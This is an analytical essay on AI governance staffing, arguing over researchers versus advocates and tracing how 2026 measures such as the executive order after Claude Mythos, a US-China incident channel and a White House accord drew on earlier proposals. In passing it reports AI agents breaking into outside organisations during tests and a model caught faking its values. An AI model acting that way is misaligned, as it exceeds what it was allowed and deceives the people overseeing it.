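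The job titles are a more serious problem, since many policy analysts in Washington spend part of their week briefing officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and is half as good at it as a professional. Even with those assumptions, there were nearly three researchers per advocate. The two groups would be equal only if he had misclassified about 73 of the 202.5 researchers, or 36%. An error that large seems unlikely, though nobody can rule it out without the list.

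### The ladder from theory to law

Having more researchers than advocates is a mistake only if research does little by itself. To show that it does little, Green-Lowe ranked activities by how many steps separate them from his goal of changing AI developers' incentives.

Level 0 consists of people who can change those incentives directly, such as legislators, regulators, judges and perhaps insurers. He thought almost nothing was happening at this level in 2025. The closest example he could find was Congress's Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

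Advocates work at level 1. He gave the example of an open letter asking California's attorney general to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The letter fits this level because it asked a named official to take a specific action.

He placed drafters at level 2, with pollsters and people who survey existing laws, and would put perhaps 10 or 20% of the field there. His level 3 covers new ideas that somebody else would have to draft and comments on other people's proposals, including arguments about where to set a compute threshold.

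Theory is at level 4, and the papers he placed there are very different from one another:

- *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* sets out the risks and benefits of openly released models without arguing for a particular rule.
- *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives about 6 of its 55 pages to suggestions. One of them is legal liability for developers, but it does not say what kind.
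- The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years.
- RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* runs to 73 pages and mostly recommends more research.
- *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares four ways of developing tests but does not tell any official what to do.

Green-Lowe called all of these papers excellent academic work. He objected that each can affect a developer only if someone uses it to improve a proposal, someone else drafts that proposal, an advocate promotes it and a legislature passes it.

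The ladder helps identify a paper's intended readers, but it implies that influence has to pass through every rung. Compute thresholds may be a counterexample, since they got into an executive order without anyone first drafting a bill. Another comes from his own list. Rishi Bommasani led the work on *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, and within two years he was helping to write both the report that Governor Newsom ordered and the European code of practice. Years of such work had made him someone officials would ask, even if the paper itself may not have won him those jobs. Tracking only what happens to each document misses this kind of influence.

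### When one more researcher is worth more than one more advocate

Green-Lowe explained his staffing argument with a building site. A crew of 1,000 can use a full-time surveyor, because a better layout helps all of them. If there are only two builders, making one of them a surveyor would be absurd. He did not write out the sum for AI governance, but it is short. Suppose that research helps only by making advocates more effective:

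total influence = number of advocates × effectiveness of each advocate

Adding one advocate to the existing 55.75 raises the total by 1 ÷ 55.75, or about 1.8%. Adding a researcher instead does more good only if the researcher makes the existing advocates more than 1.8% more effective. This assumes that both cost the same and that the new advocate is as good as the existing ones.

There are already about 200 researchers, so one more adds only 0.5% to their number. For that to make advocates 1.8% more effective, effectiveness would have to grow 3.6 times as fast, in percentage terms, as the number of researchers. If that relationship held over a larger range, doubling the number of researchers would make each advocate about twelve times as effective, which is implausible. On his assumptions, then, Green-Lowe is right by a wide margin, and the conclusion would hold even at a ratio of 3 to 1.

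It is much less secure if research also has effects that don't depend on advocates. Suppose officials read some of the research directly, and a researcher achieves half as much this way as an advocate does. The researcher then has to make each advocate only 0.9% more effective to be the better hire. If the researcher directly achieves as much as an advocate, the researcher is at least as good a hire even if no advocate reads the research. The European code's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluations is one way research can have a direct effect.

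Researchers may also go into government. If one in twenty takes a post and does as much good there as twenty advocates, this alone makes the average researcher worth one advocate. This is essentially Dafoe's field-building argument, and again the estimate should count only how much more good the researcher does than whoever would otherwise have had the job. Advocates get government jobs too, so the comparison also depends on how much more often researchers do, which nobody has measured.

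Researchers may also make poor advocates. Green-Lowe himself wrote that the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and that people who choose a life of reading and writing often aren't. A researcher who retrained and did half as well as the average advocate would add only 0.9% to the total.

The value of extra advocates may also fall as their number grows. By Green-Lowe's own estimate, an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a hundred more advocates would partly compete for the same minutes. But CAIP's two lobbyists had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, while industry had thousands of lobbyists working on AI. It is very unlikely that safety advocates were close to the point where another meeting would have been useless.

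### Five proposals from the backlog

Green-Lowe did not expect many researchers to change careers, so in his fifth essay he asked them to draft detailed policy proposals. He wanted numbers, named agencies and a step-by-step account of who does what. For example, he thought a proposal should specify that the Department of Energy hire three people to collect yearly reports on where all H100 and A100 chips are, rather than just suggest that the government could make owners of advanced chips register them. He praised a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, *An Early Warning System for AI*, which gives a budget, a staff size and an institutional home for the office it proposes. Congress's own lawyers could turn such a paper into a bill.

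He then listed eleven "orphaned" policies and what each lacked. Some have since made progress. For instance, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents that resembles the crisis hotline on his list. Five of the others show how varied the missing work was.

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away much of its profits if AI makes it extraordinarily rich. GovAI published the idea in 2020, with rates that rise with profits, as income tax rates do. Green-Lowe wrote that nobody had drafted the clause for a corporate charter or asked a company to adopt it. OpenAI had something similar. It capped its investors' returns and reserved the excess for its non-profit parent, but removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit instead received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the share price has risen more than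 tenfold after 15 years. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent months negotiating with the company and might have been able to use a ready-made clause. This is good evidence for Green-Lowe's view, although there is no way to tell whether they would have insisted on one.

The antitrust waiver comes from a 2021 proposal that Green-Lowe credits to the Institute for Law & AI. Competitors who meet to agree on minimum safety standards might be breaking antitrust law, or at least their lawyers can argue that they are. Green-Lowe wanted someone to draft a letter for the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division to sign, promising not to prosecute.

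The Justice Department already has a procedure in which companies describe a plan and ask whether it would object. Outsiders can draft the request, but the companies have to make it. No leading developer was known to have done so for safety standards by the end of 2025, and the main thing missing was a company that wanted to ask. Fear of antitrust law had not stopped all cooperation, since the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A promise from the department not to object would not prevent private lawsuits.

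Compulsory insurance would make developers pay in advance for the risks they create and give insurers a reason to inspect the developers. CAIP's co-founder Larsen strongly favoured it, but the group never worked out how much cover to require. No one had settled how large the deductible should be, which harms to exclude, or who would pay if one disaster bankrupted the insurer.

The market has since made these questions harder. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. A bill that set a high minimum for coverage might amount to a ban if no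 insurer would sell the policy. Finding out what insurers would sell takes research, and an actuary could do more of it than an advocate.

Chip location checks, part of a broader item on monitoring computing power, already had a sponsor in Senator Tom Cotton. His Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require that, within six months of passage, export-controlled chips have a way to verify their location. CAIP endorsed the bill. Green-Lowe thought it was unclear how the checks would work, and he knew of no concrete estimates of their cost or how long they would take to build.

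Researchers had described a method in which a server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification. Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, publicly opposed building in back doors or remote "kill switches". In December Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to show where its chips are, which the company described as optional for customers. So a manufacturer had answered part of the technical question within seven months. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse if it isn't passed by January 2027.

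Green-Lowe was partly mistaken about autonomous weapons. He wrote that about 30 countries had called for a ban but that none seemed to have drafted treaty text. Argentina and other governments had submitted a draft protocol to the UN talks in Geneva in 2023. Those talks work by consensus, and Russia, the United States and India have resisted a binding treaty, so more drafting would not have removed the obstacle. His criticism of a proposal to ban only weapons below 400 grams was stronger. That limit seems to go back to an 1868 declaration on exploding bullets, and nobody had shown that it would stop swarms of small lethal drones.

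A shortage of drafters explains only part of the backlog. The windfall clause lacked wording, but insurance lacked basic research, the antitrust letter lacked a company to request it, and the weapons treaty lacked support from the countries that mattered. Green-Lowe would probably accept some of this, because he claimed only that the work was missing to the best of his knowledge and asked readers to tell him what he had overlooked. He also partly overlooked state legislatures, since advocates in California had by then helped draft SB 1047 and were working on SB 53.

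### Objections to promoting more proposals

One reader of the list replied that a field should propose many more policies than it drafts, because some promising ideas turn out to be impractical or harmful. This commenter, who said they were not a policy professional, thought only the antitrust waiver, the hotline and compute monitoring were clearly good, along with the windfall clause, which seemed less pressing. The commenter objected, for example, that visas for foreign AI researchers might let in spies and that insurance might make developers careless.

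Green-Lowe answered that he didn't mind having five or ten ideas for every draft, only spending five or ten times as long on ideas as on drafting. That distinction is reasonable, but if most of the list should not go forward, somebody has to compare the proposals and reject the bad ones. That work falls at level 3 of his ladder, where he doubted that anyone should be working full-time.

Funders have worried for years that a promising policy might do harm, a doubt that Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls "sign uncertainty". In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth essay, Green-Lowe replied that such doubt is appropriate only at the very beginning of a field. He thought it was clearly better to make a chief executive get a second opinion from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. He argued that anyone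 who still objected in 2025 should at least name a downside that might outweigh the benefit.

This argument is persuasive for audits and whistleblower protection, but less so as a defence of nearly any regulation, which is how he sometimes used it. He concentrated on Congress partly because it very rarely repeals its own laws, but that durability also prolongs the harm from a badly designed law. A clause that ends the law after a few years unless Congress renews it would reduce this danger, though it would also give opponents another chance to defeat the law.

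Other readers were more worried about party politics. One commenter on the fourth essay recalled that advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the Biden administration, and that when it adopted some of them, that was enough to turn Republicans against a subject that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe thought the Republican opposition was shallow, but he agreed that the administration's executive order had been a mistake. His rule was to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. He added that the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only a little, because a company could report that its model was dangerous and then release it anyway. The commenter replied that having to report bad results gives a company a strong reason to improve them.

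The funders who turned CAIP down gave various reasons, but none said that advocacy was useless. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that it applied an especially high bar to 501(c)(4) groups, because donations to them are scarce and get worse tax treatment, and that several other advocacy groups were now doing good work. It praised CAIP's policy development but doubted its political skill. Longview said only that it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could pay for. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund feared that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable software and AI that might kill everyone, and would give up a clear message to gain influence.

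Green-Lowe complained that none of these funders gave him scores or explained how they had weighed their criteria. His complaint was fair, because without that information he could not tell what results would have been enough. But CAIP also caused some of its own troubles. A former employee later wrote that it had hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable jobs, and that disagreement about its direction had contributed to two founders leaving early. If Open Philanthropy judged CAIP correctly, the group was better at drafting than at lobbying. Its closure would then be a loss mainly to drafting, which Green-Lowe's list shows to be short of people.

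More advocates could also get in one another's way. A commenter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, wrote that everyone in the movement was pushing their own idea, which might do net harm. Many more people agree about the risks than about the remedies, so the commenter preferred to explain the risks and unite behind a few "red lines" that rival states could accept. A legislator who hears a different top priority from each group can easily conclude that the experts don't know what they want.

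Green-Lowe said his attempts to coordinate the American groups had helped somewhat. But the groups have different funders, principles and interests, and they don't change their plans just because they learn what the others are doing. If that is the main obstacle, hiring more advocates won't remove it, and the funders are probably better placed than the groups to persuade several of them to support the same bill.

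## Government responses to the AI incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 made several governments look for ways to address advanced AI, though these events were not the disaster for which Green-Lowe wanted Congress to have a bill ready. The governments' responses are therefore a rough test of whether officials use proposals that others have prepared.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. OpenAI announced a model with similar skills, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests.

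### Advice to prepare for a more willing government

At the Paris AI summit in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, who had by then moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, asked in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* what researchers and advocates could usefully do in the meantime.

She recommended three kinds of work. The first was to make better arguments to officials and the public. The second was to accept that interest was low and look for measures that also served other goals, such as building up government's ability to monitor AI or preparing for attacks on critical infrastructure. The third was to write blueprints for regulation that had no chance at the time, so that they would be ready if interest revived in response to "a stunning new capability or a high-profile AI failure",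 both of which occurred in 2026.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, applied similar reasoning to treaties. Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, published their paper in March, a month before the Mythos announcement. They thought binding international rules were close to impossible in normal times, because the United States and China both put national advantage first. They argued that a crisis might briefly change that, so governments should have "off-the-shelf" treaties ready.

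They set three conditions for such a draft. Governments should settle its scope, main obligations and wording in advance. It should be modular, so that negotiators can pick the parts that fit the crisis. Existing bodies should be able to monitor and enforce it. They also wanted governments to agree on "red lines", such as using AI to design biological weapons, that would trigger emergency procedures if crossed.

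Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of refrigerant gases. A draft led by the United States had been ready for years before an agreement became politically possible. This shows that a text prepared early can be used later, but it is a weak precedent for researchers because governments wrote the draft and were amending the Montreal Protocol, which already had members and a procedure for amendments. No comparable treaty covers the most capable AI models.

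Wilkinson and colleagues also studied three crises, including the financial crisis of 2007–08. It hit all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries could act immediately. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board out of an older forum and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, though poorer countries had little say in those rules.

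The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for responding. Wilkinson and colleagues mention in a footnote that Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. This counts against the view that having a solution ready is enough.

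Their example of failure is COVID-19, when governments disputed the origin of the virus, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization already had a procedure for declaring an international emergency and used it in January 2020, but governments then mostly acted on their own.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the harm is undeniable and affects the major powers equally. It also helps if people trust the experts in that field and suitable institutions already exist. They derived these conditions from the same few cases, so the cases can't also confirm them. Under these conditions, national action after Mythos was fairly likely, because cybersecurity has respected experts and established agencies. A treaty was unlikely because the harm was still mostly potential and American companies had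 the capability first.

### The argument that political will is the bottleneck

In July 2026 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, the French centre for AI safety, published *The bottleneck is political will, not research*. He argued that people already know enough to act, and that the main problem is that companies don't apply the best practices and governments don't enforce them. One of his examples was screening orders for synthetic DNA. Experts have recommended this fairly cheap precaution for years, but he wrote that no government requires it.

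He also cited ratings by SaferAI, a French non-profit, in which the best company scored 35% for risk management. A company that adopted all of its rivals' good practices would have scored 59%. The gap supports Segerie's argument, but the 59% score also suggests that existing practices leave much of risk management uncovered, which is a reason for more research.

He estimated that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. In meetings after the Mythos announcement, ministers' advisers were willing to discuss cyberattacks but nothing beyond them, and some asked whether it was all hype. He agreed that Anthropic was good at marketing, then explained that the underlying trend was real. Some officials in charge of AI for their governments did not know what a "jailbreak" was (a way of getting a model to ignore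 its safeguards).

Segerie disclosed that his own organisation does the kind of work he wants funders to support. His estimate rests on his own experience, mostly in France and in European and multilateral institutions, and nobody else can check it. Still, it matches what Green-Lowe reported from Washington a year earlier about officials who lacked basic facts.

He wrote that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number was doubling roughly every 5.5 months. But growth from five members to 40 over about three and a half years is three doublings, or one every 14 months. Unless most of the growth was very recent, interest in Congress has risen much more slowly than he suggested.

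### What the UN submissions contained

To measure what organisations were telling governments, Segerie and his colleagues also searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for exact words and phrases. Only one submission used the word "takeover", and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risks, such as human extinction.

A commenter pointed out that about 7% of the submissions (somewhat over 100) raised concerns about losing control of AI. Segerie added this to the essay, then read the submissions flagged as describing AI that pursues its own goals. He found that only around ten discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. The essay's figure for existential risk therefore still holds, but its first version understated how many groups worried about control. A search for exact phrases also misses submissions that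 express the same worry in other words.

More than 200 of the submissions called for "red lines", so many groups were asking for a measure without explaining the worst dangers it might prevent. Segerie had seen this happen when about ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for red lines, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The submission named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the organisations feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. Segerie admitted that CeSIA had also removed the page on risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now thinks was a mistake.

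Gabriel Alfour had made the same complaint more harshly in a February 2026 essay, blaming AI policy groups for not stating the risk plainly. Alfour has worked with ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators on extinction risk and asks them to publicly support its campaign. Segerie's best example of plain speaking also comes from ControlAI, whose only campaigner in Canada persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

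This is decent evidence that legislators will listen to a blunt message, which many policy groups had doubted. It doesn't show that they will pass a law, because signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting to impose duties that companies oppose.

### Moving people from research to advocacy

Segerie wanted AI governance to have at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. He wrote that the United States has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, a 2025 figure that his essay credits to Green-Lowe in a footnote. The short version of the essay applies this ratio to "US AI safety", but Green-Lowe had left out technical safety researchers, so the ratio for AI safety as a whole would be higher.

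According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Segerie guessed that perhaps five people in all of France were meeting policymakers and journalists about the risks of advanced AI.

He also argued that advocates have to repeat themselves. In an American study of door-to-door canvassing, a ten-minute conversation shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and he expected a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing. He therefore asked funders to stop treating a second group with the same message as redundant. His request is sensible, but the need for repetition makes advocacy more expensive than one would estimate by counting meetings.

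He said CeSIA tried to use the attention to Mythos but "made mistakes" and was "too slow". He concluded that both the analysis and the relationships have to exist before the event, much as Kingdon would have predicted. CeSIA already believed in advocacy and employed people to do it, yet it still missed much of the policy window, so moving money from research to advocacy would not be enough by itself.

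### Objections to the essay

Segerie answered several objections in the essay, starting with the worry that early rules will lock in the wrong approach. He associated this worry with Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. By Segerie's account, Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks the US government is too incompetent and self-serving to regulate it well, so light rules are safer. Segerie replied that he and Ball mainly disagree about how great the danger is. If the chance of AI systems taking over is about one in two, he argued, the risk of doing nothing far exceeds the risk of a bad rule.

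That reply will persuade only people who accept roughly his probability. It also assumes that a bad rule is merely wasteful. If a bad rule made catastrophe more likely, for example by giving an irresponsible government control of the technology, a higher estimate of the danger would be a reason to draft rules more carefully.

Another objection, from Richard Ngo, is that raising awareness without concrete proposals can backfire, because alarmed people may join the AI race, as the founders of OpenAI arguably did. Segerie partly agreed, but answered that advocates now have plenty of clear requests, including support for enforcing the European code of practice and some state laws. This is a good answer, but it depends on drafting that others did over the previous three years. Segerie still wanted research that turns political will into requirements, such as working out what the EU's AI Office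 should demand from companies.

Some officials have heard the argument and rejected it. After the AI summit in Delhi, Ball reported that people in global policy circles tend to regard human-level AI as an American imperialist idea. Segerie took this as a reason to send advocates without ties to American companies. He also accepted that groups known for advocacy can lose access to technical and diplomatic meetings, and suggested that some organisations work inside these meetings while others campaign outside them.

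In the comments, one reader doubted that existing best practices would be enough, or even most of what is needed. Segerie replied that incident reports and outside tests would show whether those practices were failing, so governments should require them in either case. The essay had also cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that strong political will, including an international agreement, could cut the chance of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. Greenblatt commented that he now expected a much smaller reduction. Segerie left the 7% in the main text but added a footnote that puts the figure at about 19%. Both figures are one person's guesses, but the higher one implies that more of the danger would remain even if advocates got what they wanted.

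Perhaps the hardest objection for Segerie is that events persuade officials more than civil society groups do. He conceded that Mythos, and Anthropic's meeting at the White House afterwards, may have done more to raise officials' awareness of cyber risk than all those groups combined. But he thought an event becomes a turning point only if people already know what it means. Many people working on AI safety had expected that a model caught faking its values would be an obvious reason to stop. When Anthropic published a paper showing a model doing roughly that, experts were arguing within days about whether it counted.

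### The executive order after Mythos

If what governments do depends on which proposals are ready, the measures of 2026 should contain details that someone had already worked out. The first major federal measure was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement.

The order nearly failed. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring on a plan to vet models before release, which one early draft would have made compulsory. By May the plan was voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the White House still called off the signing on 21 May. A few hours earlier, David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, had conveyed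 Silicon Valley's objections by phone.

Twelve days later Trump signed an executive order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called it nearly identical to the draft Politico published in May. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences. The signed order cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

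The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using this process to create a licence or any other compulsory approval.

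Researchers had already proposed the general idea of government testing. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments themselves to measure AI systems, and in 2023 Clark suggested tests for kinds of misuse that only a government with classified information could judge. The order also judges models by what they can do instead of by training compute, as other researchers had recommended. PPC Land (2026) calls the order's logic structurally identical to that of the safety review Trump had abolished 17 months earlier. Trump had therefore returned to an idea that he had rejected and that researchers had helped to spread. That is consistent with conceptual use, although officials frightened by a hacking tool might well have asked to test it even if the research had not existed.

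The details show much less sign of research. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. Researchers could have worked out how long it takes to test a model's hacking skills competently, and the answer might have mattered in an argument over 14, 30 or 90 days.

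The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could let the government punish companies it was in conflict with. The worry was plausible, since the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos appeared. A more detailed proposal might have supplied criteria, if anyone drafting the order had wanted them.

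Officials and the companies they consulted brought the order in, and a former official whom the White House still listened to nearly stopped it. Having a text ready helped, because the White House could revive the order in less than two weeks with few changes, but the government had written that text itself. CAIP's bill would have let a federal office block a dangerous release, which the order expressly avoids. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described the order as an important step, according to Fortune (2026). They might have been less welcoming if it had been binding.

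Whittlestone's advice to find measures that serve other political goals fits this case better than her advice to keep blueprints for later. The administration acted on AI because it already cared about cyberattacks. The drawback, Segerie noted, is that the order doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control.

### The incident channel with China

On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The US government called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

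Proposals for such a channel already existed. Green-Lowe's 2025 list of orphaned policies included a crisis hotline. Six months before the summit, Wilkinson and colleagues recommended emergency back-channels modelled on the Moscow-Washington hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis. They also recommended networks through which technical experts could talk directly, as cybersecurity specialists had done informally during WannaCry.

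But the Cold War hotline is well known among diplomats, so the resemblance is weak evidence that anyone used either proposal. A detailed plan would have to specify who answers the line, which incidents count and how much each side must disclose about its own companies' models. If one of those rules closely matches an earlier paper, researchers will have a stronger claim to have influenced the plan. For now, the safest conclusion is that the idea was available and the two leaders' offices introduced it.

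More ambitious texts were also available. By July a coalition of international experts had signed a draft AI treaty, as Segerie mentions in his essay. The channel that the two governments announced in September was much less ambitious. It doesn't require either country to slow down or to let inspectors see its models, which probably explains the choice better than how ready any draft was.

### The White House accord and its outside auditors

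Four days after the announcement on China, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists their companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

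Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

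AI governance researchers had proposed nearly all of this. Brundage and his co-authors recommended outside audits in 2020. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, published a paper in 2022 on how AI developers could apply the "three lines of defence", a standard way to organise risk management in large companies. In 2023 he argued that frontier developers needed an internal audit function.

The accord's structure closely resembles Schuett's but may not come from his work. He adapted the model from banking and corporate governance, where internal controls, internal auditors, an external auditor and a board committee have been normal for decades. Lawyers at any of the six companies could have based the same four layers on how their employer handles its accounts.

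The accord leaves out the details that would make an audit informative. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor and doesn't have to publish the findings. Illinois's new law, by contrast, guarantees both access for auditors and a public summary. A drafter who wanted stronger wording in September 2026 could have copied it from that statute, which the legislature had already passed, but the signatories agreed to something weaker.

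The source of the provision for auditors is harder to identify, but the companies were probably at least as important as any think tank. OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the Illinois bill, and Anthropic's chief executive had already called for compulsory outside testing. The July break-ins also influenced the text, which promises that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". CIRCIA gained its provisions on ransom payments in a similar way, after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

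The accord may still lead to binding rules. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the document at length, the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. They also promised to meet regularly to set standards.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by the same date.

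The auditors will start up to a month before the minimum standards exist. California's new laws on auditors won't help in time, because the state's criteria aren't due until January 2028. For at least a few months, someone will have to decide what an auditor of a frontier AI company should look at, how much access is enough and what counts as failing. Researchers have been writing about these questions since 2020, and six companies now have a practical reason to want answers, although the accord lets them choose the answers that are easiest for them.
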